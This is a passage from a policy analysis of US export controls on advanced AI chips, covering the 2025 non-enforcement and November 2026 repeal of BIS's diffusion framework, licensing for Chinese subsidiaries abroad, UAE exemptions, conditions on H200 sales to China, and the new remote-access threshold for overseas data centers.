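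Non-enforcement also meant that, after May 2025, companies from countries of concern could again rent advanced chips abroad without most of the limits BIS had written. In October 2023, BIS had warned that China might use rented computing power to undermine the chip controls, and said it was considering a response. The National Law Review describes the diffusion framework as an attempt to close this gap.

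### Chips for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries

The most serious dispute was over the headquarters test, which since November 2023 had required exporters to get a license to send advanced AI chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. BIS's diffusion framework changed that part of the regulations and required a license for every destination. When BIS stopped enforcing the framework, exporters had to work out whether the 2023 requirement still applied.

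The table applies each reading to an order for 5,000 H100s, which is too large for the framework's small-order exception.

| Rules in force | Singapore company with local owners | Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to May 14, 2025 | No license | License |
| Framework as written, from May 15, 2025 | License | License |
| Non-enforcement, as BIS understood it | No license | License |
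| Non-enforcement, as some exporters understood it | No license | No license |
| From November 19, 2026 | License | License |

Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that subsidiaries set up by Chinese technology companies in places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan had received advanced chips from US suppliers or regional distributors. Some of those involved argued, or assumed, that the sales needed no license because neither the seller nor the immediate buyer was in China. According to Quartz (2026), Reuters asked whether the subsidiaries had obtained Nvidia's Blackwell processors, which are much more powerful than the H100.

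On May 29, 2026, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington. It alleged that the government had effectively left Chinese companies free to buy the most advanced AI chips. On Sunday, May 31, BIS issued guidance that exporters still needed a license for Chinese companies' subsidiaries. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, BIS's position was that the non-enforcement announcement covered only the framework's new requirements. A BIS spokesperson told reporters that the guidance clarified rules "that have been in place since 2023".

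Tech Times cites a Bloomberg report that members of the administration spent the following week arguing among themselves about whether their policy had left a loophole. Tech Times puts the time between the May 2025 announcement and the guidance at nearly 18 months, but it was less than 13.

BIS had the better reading of the law. The 2023 requirement came from a separate rule, and the regulations continued to require a license for the Singapore subsidiary because they required one for every destination. Exporters could therefore say only that BIS had promised not to enforce the passage that forbade the sale, not that the regulations allowed it.

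That argument still has some value for a company facing a penalty. Tech Times wrote that companies that had dealt with the subsidiaries could face liability for sales as far back as November 2023. A company that sold chips in the summer of 2025 could cite the disagreement among officials as evidence that BIS had not made clear which license requirements it still meant to enforce. This defense is weaker for sales before the May 2025 announcement, when nobody had reason to think the 2023 requirement had lapsed, and for sales after the May 2026 guidance.

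BIS could have avoided the dispute by repealing the framework in May 2025 and restoring the earlier wording. Its November 2026 rule restored the earlier license requirements for groups of countries that include China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. BIS also stated in the rule that exporters needed a license to supply companies with a parent in a country of concern. The repeal left some arguments about the past unsettled, and Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about earlier data-center deals that gave Chinese companies remote access "significant but contestable".

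### What the repeal removed and kept

In the November 2026 rule, BIS amended ten parts of the EAR, including Part 748, which contains the VEU program. Gayed lists the main deletions:

- the license requirement for every destination;
- the list of partner countries, and the exception that let companies there buy chips without a license;
- the exception for small orders;
- the controls on model weights, including control-list entry 4E091;
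- the "Data Center VEU framework" in section 748.15, the main provision on VEU status.

Universal and National VEU status are therefore gone. BIS created both classes in the framework and wrote that it was rescinding the framework's implementing regulations. Supplement 10 also came entirely from the framework, as the source note at its end shows, so its 19 paragraphs have lost their purpose. They could hardly have worked alone anyway, because eight of them depended on provisions that BIS deleted. Seven refer to the list of partner countries and three refer to entry 4E091, with paragraphs 7 and 8 referring to both.

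It is less certain what happened to the October 2024 version of Data Center VEU. BIS created that version in a separate rule, so repealing a later amendment would not by itself remove it. But the framework had rewritten section 748.15, so BIS would have had to restore the 2024 wording to keep that version. It could have done so, since it restored other pre-framework requirements elsewhere in the November rule. Gayed reports only a removal and does not distinguish between the two versions.

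| Provision in Part 748 | When BIS created it | Position after November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Universal and National VEU | January 2025 | Gone |
| Supplement 10, the 19 paragraphs | January 2025 | No longer has any program to govern |
| Data Center VEU with conditions set by letter | October 2024 | Uncertain |
| Supplement 8, Part B, the data-center application | October 2024 | Uncertain, and useful only if the 2024 version survives |
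| Supplement 7, the public list of approved companies | 2007 | Still needed for General VEU |
| General VEU, for other kinds of company | 2007 | Outside the repeal |

Whether the 2024 version of Data Center VEU is available again matters to operators in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where chips for companies without US headquarters now need a license. Before the framework, BIS did not require a license for local companies in these countries, so they had no use for Data Center VEU. If the 2024 version is available and covers these countries, a Malaysian operator could apply once instead of needing a license for each order. Without it, and without the small-order exception, even a modest purchase may need its own license. An operator would have to ask BIS whether the 2024 version is available before preparing ten sets of documents.

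Morrison Foerster writes that BIS removed "most" of the framework, and names two parts that BIS kept. One is License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which lets companies transfer chips to one another during production without a license at each step. The other is the worldwide scope of the rule that applies the EAR to chips made abroad with US technology. BIS needed that scope for its new license requirements because most advanced AI chips are made outside the United States.

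BIS did not keep either provision to regulate security inside data centers. It is taking comments on the November rule until January 19, 2027, and could still revise the details.

### The approval record

There is no sign that BIS ever approved a data center under either version. Neither BIS's statements on the two versions nor the law firms' notes name an approved operator. This is fairly good evidence that none was approved, because BIS was supposed to publish each approved company's name and locations in Supplement 7, and an approved operator would have had good reason to tell its suppliers and investors. Still, an approval might have gone unpublished for a time, since Nixon Peabody had noted that an approval letter could be enough before BIS updated the list.

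BIS's statement that it never enforced the framework also leaves open whether it granted VEU status to any applicant, since it could in principle have done so without penalizing anyone for violating the rule.

Approvals were unlikely in the time available. The October 2024 version was in force for 103 days before the framework replaced it. An applicant had to write its plans, and the review committee then had 30 days or more to decide. A company that took two months to prepare its application would have had about six weeks left, including the year-end holidays, to secure a unanimous vote from four departments.

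The framework had been in place for 119 days when BIS announced plans to repeal it. For almost all of that time, applicants faced a new administration that might change the rules. They also had to meet building standards and undergo annual assessments, which could take a year to arrange. National applicants generally also needed their government to reach an arrangement with the US government.

After May 2025, most companies had no reason to apply for VEU status. The country allocations had been the main incentive for operators in places such as India and Poland to accept Supplement 10, and BIS was no longer enforcing the allocations. VEU status could still have reduced paperwork in the Gulf, where chips continued to need licenses, but BIS could attach conditions to those licenses.

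With no known approval, there is also no precedent for how BIS would have applied the terms it left vague, including which security plans it would have called "credible" and how much Chinese ownership it would have accepted.

### Withdrawals from the older program

BIS was meanwhile shrinking the original VEU program. *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (PolicyRisk, 2025) reports that on September 2, 2025, BIS published a rule removing three companies that run chip plants in China: Intel Semiconductor (Dalian), Samsung China Semiconductor and SK hynix Semiconductor (China). None is a Chinese chipmaker in the usual sense, despite the title, since Samsung and SK hynix are South Korean and Intel, which founded the Dalian company, is American.

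The removals took effect on December 31, 2025, which gave the companies 120 days to prepare. After that date, their suppliers needed a license for items they had previously shipped under the standing authorization. BIS estimated that this would produce about 1,000 more license applications a year, or more than six a week for each company on average. It put the extra paperwork at 495 hours, about half an hour per application. This figure excludes the larger burden on factories, which may have to wait for parts while officials review the applications.

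PolicyRisk's summary mentions no breach by any of the three companies. BIS could therefore end a standing authorization because its policy had changed, even if the holder had kept its promises. This weakens the bargain behind Supplement 10 for data centers, because an operator would pay for guard posts, new network switches and renegotiated ownership at the start, while the benefit would depend on BIS keeping the authorization in place for years. A license covers less, but an operator can usually see what it will get before spending the money.

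The comparison with data centers is limited because the chip plants were in China, where BIS had been tightening controls since 2022, and Data Center VEU never admitted sites in arms-embargoed countries. The trend also began before the change of administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's December rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), removed some companies from the program two months after BIS opened it to data centers.

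## Security conditions in later chip rules and licenses

BIS promised in May 2025 to replace the diffusion framework, but in July 2026 Kessler told Congress that the administration no longer planned to, according to a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). Officials instead wrote security conditions into separate measures. They licensed chips for data centers in the Gulf, opened some chip sales to China in January 2026, named approved recipients in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in July, and began to license remote access in November.

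### Licenses for Gulf projects

Exporters have needed licenses to ship advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the UAE since 2023, so officials could attach security terms to those licenses without using the VEU program. In November 2025 the Commerce Department announced that G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, a Saudi state-owned one, could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. The department did not publish the requirements. US law generally keeps license applications confidential, so outsiders learn the terms only if a company or an official discloses them.

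Morgan Lewis reports that some Emirati companies have built compliance programs to meet the physical security, cybersecurity and diversion requirements of earlier US authorizations. Supplement 10 covered the same subjects, but that does not show whether an Emirati site needs round-the-clock guards or a yearly outside assessment. Morgan Lewis expects these programs to shape what the US government asks of other companies in the region. If so, a newcomer in Riyadh would have to negotiate toward a standard it cannot read, much as applicants for Data Center VEU status did in 2024.

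Alvarez & Marsal's disclosure of its role at KAUST, the Saudi university, is the only public indication of who checks compliance. A reviewer of that kind could examine staff, customers and chip counts, which the yearly assessment under Supplement 10 did not cover. The disclosure does not show that Humain has a similar arrangement.

### Approved recipients in the UAE

On July 10, 2026, BIS moved the UAE out of the country group that had triggered the license requirement for advanced AI chips. It kept the requirement for the UAE but exempted the recipients named in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

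| Recipient | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | No license needed. State-owned companies and contractors do not qualify |
| G42 and Core42, a related cloud company | No license needed until April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, with their subsidiaries | No license needed |
| MGX, an Emirati investment company | License needed, but BIS intends to review applications favorably |

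BIS published no conditions on buildings, staff, customer screening or chip counts for any of these recipients. The agency made it easier for the eight American companies to import security equipment, such as thermal cameras, for their Emirati data centers, but did not require them to install any.

Conditions are usually attached to a license, so chips exported without one carry no license conditions. The terms G42 accepted in 2025 may still govern the chips it bought under license, but any terms for newer chips would have to come from an agreement outside the rule. BIS wrote that the new access was consistent with the two governments' May 2025 agreement on AI cooperation, but did not set out any security terms from it.

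Other companies can ask to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy Departments, which could block a VEU applicant, have no vote. BIS did not name any documents that an applicant must submit, whereas it named ten sets for a data center seeking VEU status.

G42 and Core42 can keep their places after April 2027 by "becoming US companies"; otherwise they have to apply again. Morgan Lewis notes that BIS did not define the phrase. It could mean reincorporating in Delaware, moving the head office or selling a majority stake to Americans. Reincorporation alone would leave the same people in control, so it would not reduce the foreign influence that paragraph 13 of Supplement 10 was meant to measure.

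BIS relied largely on the host government, citing the UAE's own export controls, its work with the US export control officer stationed there and its status as a close defense partner. This is partly reasonable because Emirati customs officers are better placed than US officials to stop a shipment of servers, but they do not see who logs in to a data center.

Listed recipients remain subject to Part 744 of the EAR, which includes BIS's November 2026 control on remote access. G42 should therefore need a license to rent large amounts of computing power to a Chinese company, even though it can receive the chips freely.

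### Selling H200-class chips to China

Since January 15, 2026, exporters have been able to seek case-by-case review for sales to China and Macau of chips with TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify. BIS published the certifications required for this review in full in the Federal Register (2026), making them the most detailed public conditions of any measure since the framework.

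| Subject | What the exporter has to provide |
|---|---|
| Product | The number of units shipped to US customers, the chip's specifications, and an explanation of any changes to them |
| US supply | Evidence that the sale will not delay US orders or take factory capacity from chips for US users |
| Volume | Evidence that exports of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed 50 percent of US shipments, measured in TPP |
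| Barred users | Confirmation that no military, weapons-related or blacklisted party will receive the chips or remote access to them |
| Customer screening | A description of the buyer's procedures for keeping such parties from gaining remote access |
| Remote users | A list of intended cloud customers from China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela |
| Cloud providers | Verification that the provider will restrict access to the chips, and to models trained on them |
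| Physical security | A description of the buyer's physical security |
| Testing | Review of every shipment by an independent US laboratory before export |

The customer conditions are more specific than those in Supplement 10. BIS had told VEUs to do "end user due diligence" without listing any checks, and had asked only National VEUs for customer lists. Here the exporter must submit the buyer's screening procedures and name certain remote users in advance. The list also includes subsidiaries abroad whose ultimate parent is in one of the eight countries, a group that the wording of paragraph 7 did not cover.

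BIS asked for far less on security at the recipient's facilities. It wrote in its summary of the rule that the recipient must have "demonstrated sufficient security procedures", but the regulation requires only a description. An exporter could describe minimal measures, such as a locked door and a night watchman, and officials would have to decide whether they were enough. The rule does not require the recipient to meet a federal cloud standard, vet staff, undergo yearly assessments, or count its chips after delivery. The published security requirements for an H200 in Shanghai are therefore lighter than those BIS had wanted for an H200 in Warsaw.

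Without BIS's agreement, a cloud provider may not transfer model weights trained on the chips to any user not disclosed in the license application. Unlike the diffusion framework, the January conditions have no minimum model size and no express exemption for publishing. Under a literal reading, a Chinese cloud company that trained a small model on its H200s and then posted the weights online would break the promise on which its supplier's license depends.

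The provider also has to keep barred parties from using, directly or indirectly, any algorithm trained on the chips. This is hard with a public chatbot, since a military researcher can open an account with a private email address. The provider could exclude known military networks and check its business customers, but it could not honestly promise much more.

An independent laboratory tests a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. This guards against an exporter selling a stronger chip under the H200 name, but it does not track chips after they reach China. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, test there and have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time, and exporters who use it then lose case-by-case review until they name another.

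BIS depends on the exporter for that, and the exporter depends on the buyer. Under Supplement 10, the recipient made the promises and risked losing its own status, whereas here the exporter certifies the buyer's conduct. Nvidia, for example, would have to vouch for the screening at a Chinese company's data center. BIS wrote that it would routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications by any method it chose, but it would struggle to inspect a data center in China if Beijing objected.

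Two of the conditions protect American buyers rather than preventing diversion. If Nvidia had shipped 600,000 H200s to US customers, for instance, it could send at most 300,000 to China and Macau. Shipping 310,000 would break the limit even if no additional barred party received a chip. Both are operating conditions, like the location limits in Supplement 10, and they also aim to keep most computing power in the United States.

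BIS kept its presumption of denial for Chinese companies outside China. A company in Shenzhen can therefore have an H200 order reviewed on its merits, but BIS would presumptively deny the same order from its subsidiary in Malaysia. The rule also covers only exports from the United States, so a supplier cannot use it to ship chips directly from a warehouse in Taiwan.

### The threshold for remote access

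In the November 2026 rule, in which BIS writes "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence, it regulated what Supplement 10 had mostly allowed, the ordinary renting of chips to Chinese companies. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that advanced AI chips will go to a data center that provides companies from countries of concern with more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power. Since an H100 has a TPP of 15,824, the threshold is

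12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s,

or about 95 servers of eight chips each. With a newer chip rated at 40,000, it would be 300 chips.

That ceiling is low compared with the diffusion framework, whose small-order exception let one buyer have more than twice as much each year. At 40 percent of peak speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold at which paragraph 7 had restricted training. BIS has in effect replaced a limit on what a customer trains with a limit on how much capacity it rents. An operator can apply the new limit by counting chips, without knowing what a customer is building. An Indian company training a large model no longer needs approval.

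BIS kept the rule as a control on chips, which let it narrow its 2009 position on cloud computing without abandoning it. The rule covers exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and the EAR treat a change in an item's use as a transfer even if nobody moves it. An operator that received H100s to serve European customers would therefore need a license to later rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. Morrison Foerster notes that this requirement applies whether or not the operator took part in the original sale. It also applies to foreign-made servers with only a small share of US content, which can otherwise fall outside the EAR.

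The new requirement apparently does not apply when a Chinese company rents chips in Virginia over the internet, because chips that stay in the United States are not exported. BIS described the rule as a response to overseas data centers.

To stop operators from splitting a customer's chips among several buildings, BIS adds up the computing power in "linked data centers". According to Morrison Foerster, these are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two halls in Johor that share a job scheduler would clearly count together, but it is harder to classify two sites that one company runs separately with a backup connection between them.

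BIS set no equivalent total for the customer. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated operators, for a total of 3,500, more than four times the threshold, without any of the operators needing a license. Five separate clusters are awkward for training one large model, but they would work well enough to run a finished model for the company's own customers.

There is also some doubt about how to count several customers at one site. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes computing power provided to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describes the total provided to "companies". If ten Chinese firms each rented 100 H100s, none would come near the threshold alone, but together they would exceed it. The word "aggregate" favors counting them together, and a careful operator would do so. Morrison Foerster suggests that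 industry consider commenting on the threshold and the method of adding up.

### Ownership checks and the recommender exception

In the same rule, BIS tells data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers thoroughly and find out whether anyone in a country of concern owns or controls them, even through other companies. This closes the largest gap in Supplement 10, which set no ownership test for customers. The control also covers indirect access, so an operator that rents 4,000 chips to an Indonesian reseller can no longer treat the reseller as the final customer if it knows that the reseller serves Chinese companies.

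The duty to investigate is wider than the license requirement. If a Chinese fund owns 30 percent of a Singapore company, the operator should find the stake, but it needs a license only if the company's headquarters or ultimate parent is in a country of concern. Finding the stake is still useful because it may lead the operator to an agreement that gives the fund real control.

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user, saying they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception could be large, because big retailers and social media companies can use many thousands of chips for this work. It also requires the operator to know what the chips are doing, a problem that a capacity limit avoids.

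A Chinese retailer's Singapore subsidiary would need no license to rent 2,000 H100s for product recommendations. If it moved 1,000 of the chips to training a chatbot, it would pass the threshold, but its account, contract and bill would stay the same. To detect the change, the operator would need usage logs or a right to audit the customer, and even then the two kinds of work can look similar from outside. Paragraph 15 of Supplement 10 had at least required operators to keep such logs.

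### The 90-day deadline

Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to companies from countries of concern have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Otherwise, they face "future export restrictions". An application still pending on that date may not be enough.

The deadline affects companies that bought chips in the confused months after May 2025. In guidance of May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told genuine data-center operators that they need not stop using, storing or servicing chips they already held, "until further notice". An operator could reasonably have read that as permission to keep serving its customers, but six months later the largest of those customer contracts need approval.

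BIS reviews these applications case by case, without a presumption of denial, so some Chinese companies may keep their rented chips. Officials could use the licenses to require logs, customer lists or inspections, and the conditions would probably be as private as those for G42.

### Five more countries

For chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, BIS exempted companies with a US headquarters or parent, provided that the exporter, or whoever passes the chips on, files reports. Under Supplement 10, the data center itself was responsible for the twice-yearly count.

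Like Universal VEU status, the exemption is based on trust in American companies, but it drops most of the conditions they had to meet. BIS's summary of the rule includes no requirement for an exempt operator in Johor to have guards, vet its staff or bring in an outside assessor. The operator must still screen its customers under the remote-access control.

A US address alone is a weak safeguard, since the August 2025 smuggling case involved a California company. How easily a front company could use the exemption depends on what BIS accepts as a headquarters and how closely officials read exporters' reports.

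BIS also no longer seeks arrangements with host governments like those that National VEUs needed. It now warns that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements, a lower status in the export-control system or blacklisting of the companies involved. The Commerce Secretary can also extend the chip license requirement to more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. This approach gives governments a stronger reason to act, but they have not promised anything that officials could hold them to.

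### Reactions to the November rule

News coverage of the rule is easy to misread. The new control covers data centers outside arms-embargoed nations that serve companies from those nations. Sales to data centers inside those nations already needed licenses, although CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) summarizes the rule as restricting those sales. Customers below the threshold and customers running recommender systems need no license, and BIS may approve the rest, although the title of ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) suggests a complete ban.

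BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations says, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Treasury has long traced hidden owners in its sanctions work, which may help explain the rule's emphasis on customers' ownership. Operators will still take their questions about linked data centers to BIS, whose staff must interpret and enforce a text they did not write.

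### The exports program and the Remote Access Security Act

The administration has also promoted exports of American AI. President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by Executive Order 14320 on July 23, 2025, to support "full-stack" packages, which combine chips and data-center equipment with models and applications. The order lists security and cybersecurity measures for AI models and systems as part of a package but sets no technical standard for them. It leaves participants subject to the ordinary export controls and end-user policies.

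The program offers government support for a sale, including help with financing, so officials could make that support depend on security. For example, a consortium selling a data center to Kenya might have to show how it would protect the models it installed. But a seller that doesn't need federal help could ignore the program, and its chips might not need a license either.

Congress has concentrated on remote access. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. Despite that title, the House vote alone did not change any controls. If the bill does not become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

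The bill would still matter after the November rule because it would bring remote access itself under export-control law. BIS has had to attach its new requirement to the export or transfer of a chip. Direct authority over access would give BIS a firmer legal basis if an operator challenged the rule in court, and might let it cover chips that never leave the United States. But because the bill is about access, it is unlikely to bring back requirements for guards, staff vetting or chip counts.

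### What came back from Supplement 10

The table sets the main requirements of Supplement 10 beside the closest published condition in the later measures. Private license terms may contain more.

| Supplement 10 | Closest later condition | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP High, guards and a yearly outside assessment | Description of the buyer's physical security (January 2026) | No standard and no assessor |
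| Tests of employees' past employers | None | |
| Test for foreign influence over the operator | Exemption for US-headquartered companies (November 2026) | Depends on headquarters, not on who has influence |
| Unspecified checks on customers | Checks on customers' direct and indirect owners (November 2026) | Stricter |
| Approval for training the largest models | License for renting out more than 12,000,000 TPP (November 2026) | Covers most uses, but only for companies from countries of concern |
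| Twice-yearly chip counts by the operator | Reports by exporters (November 2026) | Nothing from the operator after delivery |
| Rules for storing controlled model weights | Promise not to transfer weights to undisclosed users (January 2026) | Covers smaller models, but only on chips sold to China under the rule |
| Limits on the share of chips abroad | Cap on sales to China as a share of US sales (January 2026) | Applies to a seller's exports of one chip |
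| Arrangement with the host government | Threat of restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion (November 2026) | Pressure in place of promises |
| Rules on human rights, Chinese equipment and outbound investment | None | |

Officials kept and strengthened the conditions aimed at customers. This fits the known cases, in which barred companies allegedly used front companies and subsidiaries far more often than burglary. Officials dropped the conditions least connected to diversion, such as the investment rules and the ban on Chinese AI chips. It is harder to explain why they dropped the chip counts, which cost less than guards and assessments and directly addressed the resale of hardware.

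The security conditions have also moved from the operator to the exporter. An exporter knows what it shipped and can refuse the next order, but it does not run the data center. If 200 servers leave a Malaysian data center a year after delivery, the exporter's reports of what it shipped will still be accurate but won't show the removal. Officials can require a Malaysian-owned operator to count its servers as a condition of its license. An American-owned competitor in Malaysia needs no license, so officials would have to add the requirement to the terms of its exemption.
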